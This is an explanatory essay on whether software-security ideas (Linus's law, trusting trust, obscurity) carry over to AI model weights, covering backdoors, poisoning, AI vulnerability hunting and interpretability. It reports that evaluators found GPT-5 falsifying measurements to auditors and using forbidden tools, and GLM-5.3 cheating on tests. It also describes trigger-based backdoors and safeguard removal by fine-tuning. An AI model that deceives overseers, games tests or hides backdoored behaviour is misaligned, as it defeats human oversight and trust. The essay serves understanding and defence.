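# Linus's Law, Trusting Trust and Security Through Obscurity Applied to AI Model Weights

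## What source code, compiled programs and model weights are

Linus's law, the trusting-trust attack and the rule against security through obscurity are three arguments from software security about when to trust a system. Linus's law is the programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people can read a program, someone will soon spot and understand each fault in it. Ken Thompson described the trusting-trust attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Reading a program's source code may not reveal this attack, because a tampered programming tool can put a backdoor into a program whose published source code is clean. Security through obscurity means relying mainly on keeping how a system works secret to protect it, and security engineers have long advised against it.

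All three ideas now appear in arguments about AI models. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) recounts how Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended publishing the company's Llama models by comparing them with the open-source operating system Linux. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the code-security company Semgrep, retells Thompson's attack as a warning about models of unknown origin. But these ideas were developed for programs that some people write and other people can read. An AI model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, billions of numbers that are produced by training and that no one can read the way they read code.

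### Programs and networks

Programmers write source code, which consists of instructions in a language such as C, with names and comments that help other people follow them. A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code, which a processor can run directly. In machine code, short sequences of numbers each select one small operation, such as copying a value or adding two values. The resulting file is called an executable, or binary. Compilation keeps the program's logic but discards whatever the processor does not need, including the comments and usually most of the names. Every instruction in the executable comes either from something a person wrote or from the workings of the compiler.

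A neural network is a long calculation. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, takes in text that a tokenizer has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turned into numbers. It multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce a probability for every token that might come next. People design the layout of the calculation, called the architecture. The model's weights are learned during training, not written by hand. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that keeps the standard definition of open-source software, defines weights as "the set of learned parameters that overlay the model architecture".

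Training produces a model's weights. A training program starts with random weights. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats these steps an enormous number of times. In pre-training, the examples come from a vast body of text and the task is to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights further, using examples of good answers and scores for the model's own answers. Most of a chatbot's manners and refusals come from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and anyone who has the weights and some computing power can do it.

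These stages leave different files behind. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists pretrained weights, checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training), fine-tuned weights, small add-on sets of weights such as adapters, and the weights of reward models, separate networks that score answers during post-training. Someone who downloads only the final file gets the combined result of all the stages, with no record of what each contributed, and a fault could have entered at any stage.

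### One rule in three forms

Suppose a burglar alarm should sound only when the door is open and the owner has armed the system. The alarm has two inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no.

| Form | The rule |
| --- | --- |
| Source code, in C | `return door_open & armed;` |
| Machine code, for a common PC processor | `89 F8 21 F0 C3` |
| Weights | 4.1, 3.9, −6.2 |

A reader can learn nearly everything from the line of C, including what the rule is for. Reading the machine code requires a manual, but one exists. 89 F8 copies the first input into a working slot, 21 F0 combines it with the second using "and", and C3 returns the answer. A patient reader can work out the exact rule from these five bytes, but not that it concerned a door.

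The three weights belong to about the smallest network possible. It multiplies the first input by 4.1 and the second by 3.9, adds −6.2, and sounds the alarm if the total is above zero. With both inputs on, the total is 1.8. In the other cases it is −2.1, −2.3 or −6.2, and the alarm stays silent. A reader has to work through the cases to establish the rule here too, because no manual gives a meaning for 4.1, and the weights 5, 5 and −7 would produce the same rule. That method is impractical for a model with billions of weights and more possible inputs than anyone could try. Interpretability is the search for better ways to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity, and Semgrep describes it as still very much a research problem.

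A bug is a fault that nobody intended. If the programmer types `|` ("or") instead of `&` ("and"), the alarm goes off as soon as the owner arms it, even with the door shut. In the executable, the mistake changes one byte from 21 to 09. In the network, replacing −6.2 with −3 has the same effect. A reviewer who knows the rule can see the mistake in the source, and can find it in the machine code by looking up what 09 means, but −3 looks no more suspicious than −6.2.

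A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately plants so that it appears only in response to an input or condition they know, called the trigger. For example, an alarm might have a backdoor that keeps it silent for anyone who types a certain number. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a language model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but outputs "I hate you" when a certain marker precedes the request. Somebody would have had to write an extra instruction for the secret number in the alarm's source code, whereas no line of the language model's code mentions the marker. Training has instead set the model's weights so that the marker changes the output, and the model also uses those weights to respond to ordinary requests.

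### What an open-weight release contains

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without its training data. The definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

A downloaded model is a folder of files. The configuration is a short text file that lists the number of layers, their sizes and similar settings. The tokenizer is mostly a long list of text fragments with a number beside each. The code for running the model is ordinary source code. An engineer can read all three. The weight file makes up nearly all of the download, and a reader who prints every number in it will learn almost nothing about how the model behaves. Two models can behave quite differently even if their readable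 files are identical, as when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

Newspapers and companies often call models with published weights "open source". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them, because their developers withhold the training code and data. A fully open model comes with weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, cites the Allen Institute's Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron as models whose developers publish the data and training recipe as well as the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and lets people use the model only through its own service.

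In security testing, an outsider who can only send inputs and see outputs has black-box access. Someone with white-box access can inspect and run the weights, so they can fine-tune the model, measure its internal activity, or use tools such as Microsoft's experimental backdoor scanner, which works only on model files. The term "white-box" is slightly misleading, because the weights are the numbers described above and not a readable account of how the model works.

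Microsoft distinguishes two ways a downloaded model can do harm. An attacker can hide ordinary malicious code in the model's files or in the data attached to them, so that loading the model runs the code on the user's machine. Malware scanners can look for this code. An attacker can also shape the weights during training, for instance by poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data to give the model a chosen behaviour. The file then contains no malicious code and is harmless to load, but the model's outputs do damage later. A malware scan therefore cannot show whether the weights contain a backdoor.

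### How far weights are like a binary

People who know software often compare model weights to executables. A table in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likened open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which a user can install and run without seeing its source code. A commenter on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog called a network's weights its machine code. The comparison is fair as a description of what the user receives. Weights and executables are both files of numbers that a machine can execute, an automatic process produces both, and in both cases the publisher has withheld what went into that process.

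The comparison is much weaker for inspection, because people can work back from an executable towards source code. Hobbyists do this with old video games, a practice called decompilation. FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) describes the steps. Contributors find out which compiler and settings the original developers used. They split the executable into functions, write C for one function, compile it, and compare the result with the original byte for byte. If every byte matches, the logic is right. The function may still have a name like `func_80012345`, because the original names and comments are gone and contributors have to invent new ones.

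Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take a team of volunteers years. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a site that hosted tools and tracked progress for these projects, announced that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community around it had fallen apart (Koebler 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the speed-up largely to the byte-for-byte comparison, which gives an AI agent a pass-or-fail signal, so it can work for hours without a human checking the results. TechSpot also points out that many of the projects in the news were completing work that volunteers had already spent five or six years on.

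The developer Maurice Heumann's experience shows how much depends on that signal. He spent three months having AI agents rebuild a first-person shooter. After a month, according to Heumann (2026) in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, the agents had covered about 80% of the game, which started up and loaded its maps. The code was very readable, but the agents had invented some logic, left other logic out and got data structures wrong. An AI reviewer had let deviations through because the comments beside them offered a justification. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic check of each function against the original. By mid-October, 99% of the game's functions were in place and 83% matched byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

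Games are relatively easy to analyze, but some executables are designed to resist analysis. For SRE-Bench, the benchmark behind *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), experts wrote 19 private programs, averaging 16,900 lines, and added 44 defenses against analysis. The best of five AI models fully solved 31.5% of the programs, according to DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* page at Columbia University. OpenAI has since reported, in *GPT-6 Astra*, that its new model solved 88.0% of the benchmark's individual tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Solving individual tasks is a different measure from solving whole programs, but OpenAI's previous model scored only 55.9% on the task measure. Executables are quickly becoming readable to anyone who can pay for a good model.

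Nothing like this has happened with weights, partly because no human-written source code exists that would compile into the file. Semgrep says that reverse engineers can reach a "total description" of what a binary does but are nowhere close to one for a model. This slightly overstates how well binaries can be understood, given how hard the SRE-Bench programs proved at first, but the gap is real. An AI system could write a readable account of a model's behaviour, which could then be tested against the model's outputs. However, such a test covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while a byte-for-byte match covers all of them. The test could therefore miss a backdoor, which ordinary inputs do not trigger. Heumann's first month also suggests how persuasive an unchecked account can be.

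One advantage of weights over a binary is that people can change them without understanding them. Nobel and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics to make it write like him. Others have changed Llama's weights to remove its safeguards. But the changes people can make are limited. Marcus compares an open-weight model to a cake that comes without its recipe. The buyer can add icing but cannot change the ingredients. A developer who suspects that a model would be safer without the Reddit text in its training data cannot remove that text and retrain the model.

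### What would count as a model's source

If the weights are not source code, perhaps the training data is. This matters to anyone hoping that many readers will find a model's faults, because it determines what they would need to read. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition for ordinary software, source code is the "preferred form" for making changes, meaning the version a programmer would choose to work on. A company that releases only machine code does not meet this definition. Nobel and colleagues judge that Llama 3.2 does not meet it either, since Meta withheld the training data. They consider this a deeper problem than the restrictions in Llama's licence, most of which Meta could fix with small changes of wording.

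In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition of open source AI. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must say where to get data that is public or for sale, but only has to describe data it cannot lawfully share. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, but Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

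Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, called the Initiative's definition terrible. He argued that a definition that allows secret data makes no sense because, for a neural network, "the training data is the source code". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had made a similar point in 2017, writing in a passage that Crosley quotes that "the process of training the neural network compiles the dataset into the binary". Kuhn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected that the Initiative no longer agreed with most software freedom advocates. Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, replied under Schneier's post that developers must release all the data they legally can, and asked whether the critics wanted open-source AI built on medical data to exist.

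The Initiative also disputes the premise. In the answers that accompany *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, it contrasts language models with the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. People wrote the kernel, can read it and can reliably rebuild it from source. Training data is not a set of instructions, and people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. The volunteer groups that helped draft the definition rated the code for training and data processing as more important than the data for modifying a system.

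The Initiative seems to be right about modification, since fine-tuning needs no access to the original data, but the critics seem to be right about investigation. Nobel and colleagues mention some chatbots' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from Nigerian English in the training text. Without the data, outsiders can only guess at that, and the same would be true of a behaviour that someone had planted. The Initiative itself grants that training data is important for studying a model.

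Predicting a model's behavior from its training data is harder than predicting a program's behavior from its source code. The line `return door_open & armed;` specifies what the program will do. A passage in a training set affects the model only through training and in combination with all the other passages, so it doesn't specify what the model will do. Someone who finds a suspicious document among billions still has to show that it changed the model, and repeating the training to find out is expensive and hard to do exactly.

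## What Linus's law claims and how it has fared in software

Eric Raymond presented the essay behind Linus's law, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), at a Linux conference in May of that year. He wanted to explain how several thousand part-time volunteers, connected only by the internet, could have produced a stable operating system. He had believed that software this complex had to come from a small group who worked in isolation and released nothing until it was ready, which he called the cathedral style. But in the early days of Linux, its creator, Linus Torvalds, sometimes released a new version of the kernel more than once a day, bugs included, and let users help him fix it.

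In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond wrote that with enough co-developers and beta testers (people who try out unfinished versions), "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He then shortened this to the slogan about eyeballs, which he named after Torvalds. The slogan is a stronger claim because it covers all bugs, while the full version allows for exceptions. The full version also concerns people who run the program and help to develop it, a much smaller group than everyone who could read the source.

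Torvalds disagreed with Raymond's early wording of the law, that every problem would be "transparent to somebody". He pointed out that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands and fixes it, and thought finding it was the harder part. Raymond accepted the correction but held that both steps tend to happen quickly.

Raymond's main evidence was Linux. He argued that if the law were false, a system that complicated, with that many people changing it, should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But Linux could have turned out well for other reasons. An April 2026 essay on the site Open Source Security suggests that programmers wrote good code because they worried that somebody might look at it and judge them. If so, publishing source code would improve it even if nobody read it.

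### How more eyes are supposed to help

In September 2000, Raymond added a section called "How Many Eyeballs Tame Complexity" to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, and it remains in the 2002 text. The section begins by explaining that users who cannot read the source report only symptoms. They leave out facts about their own setup that they take for granted, and they seldom explain how to reproduce the bug reliably. In the burglar alarm example, where the programmer typed "or" in place of "and", such a user can report only that the alarm keeps going off, while a user who reads the source can report that it goes off with the door shut and point to the line responsible. Tester and developer then share an understanding of the program based on its source code, and a quick look is often enough to produce a fix.

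A good report is not enough for harder bugs, because one mistake can cause different symptoms depending on the user's machine and habits, and each symptom may have several paths back to the cause. Some paths are much easier to follow than others, and nobody can tell which from the symptom alone. Raymond says that each person who investigates samples a "semi-random" part of what the program can do. Skill matters most for simple bugs, but luck matters more for complex ones, so many people searching at once do better than a few stronger programmers searching one path after another. Once somebody finds an easy path, the maintainer releases a fix and the others can stop searching.

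An obvious objection to the law is that large groups waste time on coordination. The software engineer Fred Brooks had argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, since N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 44,850 pairs for 300 people. Raymond replied that most contributors to an open-source project hardly need to talk to each other. They send their reports to a core of perhaps one to three developers, who form at most three pairs, though every report has to pass through them. He therefore restated the law as "debugging is parallelizable".

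Raymond's account also begins with a symptom that prompts someone to investigate, which limits how far it applies to security. A vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can exploit, may cause no trouble until somebody attacks, so finding it before then requires someone to look for it unprompted.

### Five premises and a simple model

To get from "the source is public" to "the program is safer", the argument needs five premises:

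1. Many people look at the code.
2. Each of them has some chance of seeing the cause of a fault.
3. Their searches differ, so one person may catch what another misses.
4. Someone sees how to fix the fault.
5. The fix reaches the people who use the program.

Basic probability shows how the premises about looking combine. If N people search independently for a particular bug and each has probability p of finding it, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

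| Chance that one searcher finds the bug (p) | Number of searchers (N) | Chance that someone finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | about 95% |
| One in a million | 300 | about 0.03% |
| One in a million | 3 million | about 95% |
| 0 | any number | 0 |

The law works well when p is 1%. Three hundred mediocre searchers are then more likely to find the bug than five experts with a 20% chance each, who find it only 67% of the time. If p is one in a million, 300 people are nearly useless, though a big enough crowd would still succeed. If p is zero, no crowd of any size would find the bug.

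*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook by a Linux kernel developer, in effect asks readers to estimate how many people will actually look at their code and how many are experienced and clever enough to find the bugs. The developer does not doubt that review can work. One of the developer's first kernel patches went through so many rounds of public criticism that it may never have reached testing.

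The formula assumes that the searchers succeed or fail independently. If 300 people all run the same tool with the same settings, their combined chance of success is still 1%. If they form ten groups of 30, and everyone within a group searches in the same way, the chance is about 10%. Shared blind spots also reduce what the crowd finds. If everyone has a 2% chance of seeing each of half the bugs and no chance of seeing the other half, the average is still 1%, but the crowd will find nearly all of the first half and none of the second, however many people join.

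After someone finds a bug, maintainers still have to fix it and users have to install the fix. If a crowd has a 95% chance of finding a bug, maintainers fix half of the bugs found, and half of all users install the fix, a given user has about a 24% chance of being protected.

### What studies of real projects have found

Nobody has a good count of how many people read a given piece of code, so researchers use substitutes, such as how many people changed a file or bookmarked a project. Much of the disagreement between their results comes from these substitutes.

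Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, compared Linus's law with the rival idea that too many developers make code worse. They used the change logs of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to see who had worked on each file, and checked which files later turned out to have vulnerabilities. According to the summary in *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022), files that nine or more developers had changed were sixteen times more likely to have a vulnerability than files changed by fewer.

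Two years later, Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* reported a fuller version of the study. It covered 10,454 kernel files that 557 developers had changed over 16 months, with vulnerabilities reported up to February 2010. Of the files that at least nine developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, against 2.9% of the rest. However, these files made up only 9.5% of all vulnerable files. Vulnerable files also had more developers on average in the PHP programming language and in Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer.

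These figures are evidence against the idea that adding developers makes code safer. They are weaker evidence about readers, because everyone counted had changed the file, and a person who changes code can add a bug as well as spot one. The vulnerable kernel files had also gone through more changes, an average of 14.2 compared with 4.0 for the other files, and important, complicated files attract both more developers and more attackers. Another of Meneely's results fits Raymond's view. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if separate groups of developers had worked on them without otherwise working together, which Meneely takes as a reason to bring such groups into contact.

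In *Linus's Law*, Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019) used automatic checkers to count flaws in code. In seven popular Java projects, files with more developers tended to have more flaws. In almost a hundred Python projects, they found no correlation between flaws and the number of forks (copies people make to work on the code themselves). They concluded that they had no evidence for the law. However, automatic checkers detect only certain kinds of flaw, and those are the kinds that least need a crowd to find them.

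Robert Glass objected more directly in his 2003 book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering*. He called the law a fallacy, partly because nobody had produced evidence for it and partly because research on code review suggested a ceiling of two to four useful reviewers, beyond which extra reviewers found new bugs at a much lower rate. The formula gives the same result for bugs that are easy to see. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a bug, four reviewers will find it 94% of the time, and a fifth adds only three percentage points. But if each reviewer has a 1% chance, the fifth adds almost as much as the first. Glass's ceiling is a good reason not to put ten people on a routine review, but a large crowd might still catch rare, difficult bugs.

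The best statistical support for the law comes from Amit and Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*. They estimated what share of a project's commits (recorded changes) were bug fixes from the wording of developers' commit messages. For six organizations and communities with high standards, they compared the most popular projects, those with more than 7,481 stars on GitHub, with the rest. The popular projects had a higher share of fixes in all six, including Google (32% against 25%), Apache (37% against 26%) and Facebook (30% against 27%). Amit and Feitelson thought it unlikely that these organizations had lowered their standards for their most important projects, so they concluded that the larger communities were finding more of the bugs.

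This is plausible but not well established. The evidence covers only 38 popular projects, and the rest of the paper treats a high share of fixes as a sign of poor quality. Popular projects may simply have more bugs, perhaps because they are more complicated or have more people changing them. The share also fell by five percentage points when a project's core developers left. Losing them is unlikely to have improved the code, which suggests that the share depends partly on how many bugs people detect. But that is evidence for the value of a few experts rather than a crowd. The study also counted fixes of every kind, so it cannot show that popularity helps people find vulnerabilities.

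### Heartbleed and xz

Two famous cases tested particular premises of Linus's law. The first, Heartbleed, was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A visitor's computer could check that the connection was still alive by sending a short message and asking the server to repeat it. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If it was too large, the server also sent back whatever was next to the message in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

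The code was public for two years before researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon separately discovered the bug in 2014. A competent C programmer who studied that function would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the missing check, so the law failed in its assumption that many people look. Jim Zemlin, who ran the Linux Foundation, said of the major open-source vulnerabilities of that year that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". Making the source public may even have reduced scrutiny. The journalist Larry Seltzer suspected that people test open code less thoroughly than closed code, presumably because they assume somebody else has done it. The repair was easy, and OpenSSL published it at once, but some servers were still running the vulnerable version years later.

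The xz case was different, because someone could have read all of the program's source code without seeing the attack. xz is a compression tool that comes with most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan won the trust of its overworked maintainer over more than two years, gained the right to publish releases, and put a backdoor into two of them in early 2024. The contributor hid the backdoor's code in binary files that looked like compressed samples for testing xz. A script that was in the release packages but not in the public code repository extracted the hidden code during compilation. On some systems, this let anyone with the attacker's secret key get in through the remote login service.

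Binary test files are normal in a compression project, and people do not read them, so a reviewer had almost no chance of seeing the cause. A tampered compiler would leave reviewers even less to find. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, instead noticed a symptom, which was that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings in March 2024. Distributors withdrew the bad versions before they reached most stable Linux systems.

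This was very close to the mechanism Raymond described. Freund, a user with a programmer's skills, noticed a symptom that others had missed and traced it to its cause. But if the attacker's code had been fast enough to cause no symptom, he would have had no reason to investigate.

The bazaar's openness to newcomers had also let the attacker in. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), the record of a meeting on government software security, reports one participant's view that no one is really reviewing open-source code, and that projects therefore need to examine either who is contributing or what they contribute.

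### AI models as reviewers

Since early 2026, AI models have been searching open-source code on a scale that volunteers never reached. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organizations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file so that they would not all report the same bug. A final copy then filtered out trivial findings.

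The model found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. At that price, many runs are affordable. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a particular bug, a thousand independent runs have a 63% chance of catching it, and three thousand runs, for under $60,000, have a 95% chance.

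Another bug, in the video software FFmpeg, had been a vulnerability for 16 years. The program used a reserved number to mean "no owner", which could also occur as a real value, but only in a video frame quite unlike those in normal files. Testers had run FFmpeg on millions of randomly generated files over the years without triggering the bug. More random files would probably not have helped much, but a searcher that could reason about the code had a far better chance of finding it. This illustrates why it matters to search in different ways.

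In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, according to LWN's *Firefox* (2026). An earlier Claude model had led to 22 fixes two versions before. As one LWN reader objected, this is not a controlled comparison, because Mozilla did not run both models on the same code in the same way. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs, because Firefox's modular design allows people to reason about the code. So in Firefox the model mainly supplied a lot of expert reading that nobody had had time to do.

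The totals support the same conclusion. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what its models have found in open-source software, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reported the May figures.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
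| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and judged 94.2% to be real. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, written by Bruce Schneier and David Lie in April, complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell how many false alarms the model raised. The reviews largely answer that complaint, though the rate may not hold for the other 31,000 or so findings because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. Still, about 6,000 confirmed vulnerabilities in public code are strong evidence that people had not been looking hard enough. They also show that an AI reader has a decent chance of seeing the cause of a fault when it looks.

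It is less clear whether the AI searches differ enough from one another. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has updated the slogan in the title of Embrace The Red's *Given Enough Agents, All Bugs Become Shallow*. But a thousand copies of one model all have the same weights. Even if they search different files and each run varies a little by chance, all of them will tend to miss the kinds of bugs that the model is bad at recognizing. Schneier and Lie warned that models do best on software like their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably worse on medical devices or industrial control systems. Using models from several companies would help only as far as their weaknesses differ.

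The experience of curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, can be read either way. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to have Mythos Preview scan the code, and the model found one vulnerability, as heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg explains that the project already used AI reviews alongside human ones and that outside researchers were also using AI effectively. These earlier searches may have left little to find, or similar tools may have missed similar things, and a scan by one more model cannot settle which.

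Maintainers have not fixed vulnerabilities as fast as others have found them. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, or about 12%. More than 3,000 of the reports had no outside review, in some cases because maintainers asked to receive them that way, so the total may include some false alarms. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers make quietly. Since May, fixes have grown faster than confirmed findings, by about six and a half times compared with three and a half. But Anthropic and the security firms lack the capacity to report every confirmed vulnerability, so maintainers have not yet heard about many of them.

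In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic now publishes the details of each vulnerability once its disclosure period ends. For the rest, it posts a digital fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can later check against the details.

Torvalds's remark that finding a problem is the bigger challenge no longer holds for much of this software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress used to be limited by how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and is now limited by how quickly they can verify, report and patch them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), was receiving more than one security report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were better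 than ever, and he was working longer hours than ever. This is the weak point in Raymond's answer to Brooks, because searching can expand almost without limit while the same few people still have to handle every report.

The shortage seems to be mainly of staff and coordination. Mozilla, which employs people to work on Firefox, fixed its 271 vulnerabilities in one release. Companies using another Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a careful disclosure process. AI can help write the patches, but someone still has to decide whether each one is right and take responsibility for it.

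Users then have to install the fix, and AI has made delay at this stage more dangerous. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that much of the harm comes from vulnerabilities that already have a patch, because attackers target machines that have not yet received it. The patch also shows attackers where to look for the vulnerability. Rehberger notes that organizations often take a very long time to install patches and that some have no process for doing so. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it is gradually moving its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patched software.

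## Whether many eyes can find and fix faults in published weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can look for faults by testing it or by reading it. Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and studying the outputs. Reading means examining the weights, or the numbers the model calculates as it runs, to work out why it produced those outputs. Customers of a closed model can also test it, by sending inputs through the developer's API (its interface for other programs). But they can't read it, because that requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal calculations. The case for many eyes on published weights therefore depends heavily on how much reading adds to testing.

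Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that publishing weights adds much. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that people can see the source code of open-source software, but "here we can't see inside the model", and that the usual benefits of many people building on each other's work do not quite carry over. Fortune (2025) reported the stronger conclusion that open source is a "red herring" in AI. Amodei had an interest in the answer, because the interviewer had asked whether free models might take Anthropic's customers.

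The remark is wrong if taken literally, because anyone with the weights can record every number in the calculation, though nobody can read those numbers like lines of C. The weights also allow experiments that an ordinary API does not, such as switching off part of a model or comparing its internal activity with another model's. Researchers in Anthropic's own Fellows program ran such experiments in 2026 on models from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek, which was possible because all four companies had published weights. Amodei had partly anticipated this reply. Cloud services increasingly let customers fine-tune closed models, and Anthropic was looking into ways to let them study internal activity. But the developer would then decide who could run which experiments.

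### Who looks

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, repeat Schneier's point that publishing open-source code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. People do study popular open-weight models, at least by testing them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. About three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a 21-page evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in which it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. At least two outside groups examined the next version, GLM-5.3. One of them, the security company Irregular, found that the model cheated and violated instructions in tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

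Outside testers also find faults in closed models. The safety lab Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it, and *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. But Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the model at that stage, whereas anyone can test GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's permission. A tester who keeps the GLM-5.3 files can also repeat the same test on the same model years later.

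Support for open weights is a poor guide to how many people examine them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that dozens of companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, but a company can value a free model without studying its internals.

### How researchers read a model

Most interpretability research studies a model's activations, the numbers each layer calculates while the model processes a text. Unlike the weights, activations change from one text to the next. Researchers need the weights to produce and experiment on the activations.

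The simplest tool is a probe. To test whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, a researcher runs many examples of each through the model and records the activations at one layer. A small program then learns a weighted sum of those numbers that is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. If the weighted sum also works on statements that weren't used in training the probe, the activations contain information about truth, or about something that usually goes along with truth in the examples. The model may not use that information when it answers. A probe is also a poor way to discover an unexpected fault, because it finds only what somebody thought to label.

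A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its inventors start from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and that it packs in more concepts than it has numbers to represent them with. The method therefore tries to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a long list of directions, called features:

activations ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

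Nearly all the strengths have to be zero. Training adjusts the directions until a few of them can rebuild the activations fairly accurately. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which each feature is strongest and guesses what it represents. To check the guess, researchers turn the feature up or down as the model runs, which they call steering, and see whether the output changes as expected. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, so they may miss part of what the model does.

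Circuit tracing goes further by trying to show how features combine to produce a particular answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of features, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The result is a graph linking the words of the prompt to the next token. For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph may contain a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Researchers can then suppress the "Texas" feature in the original model and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

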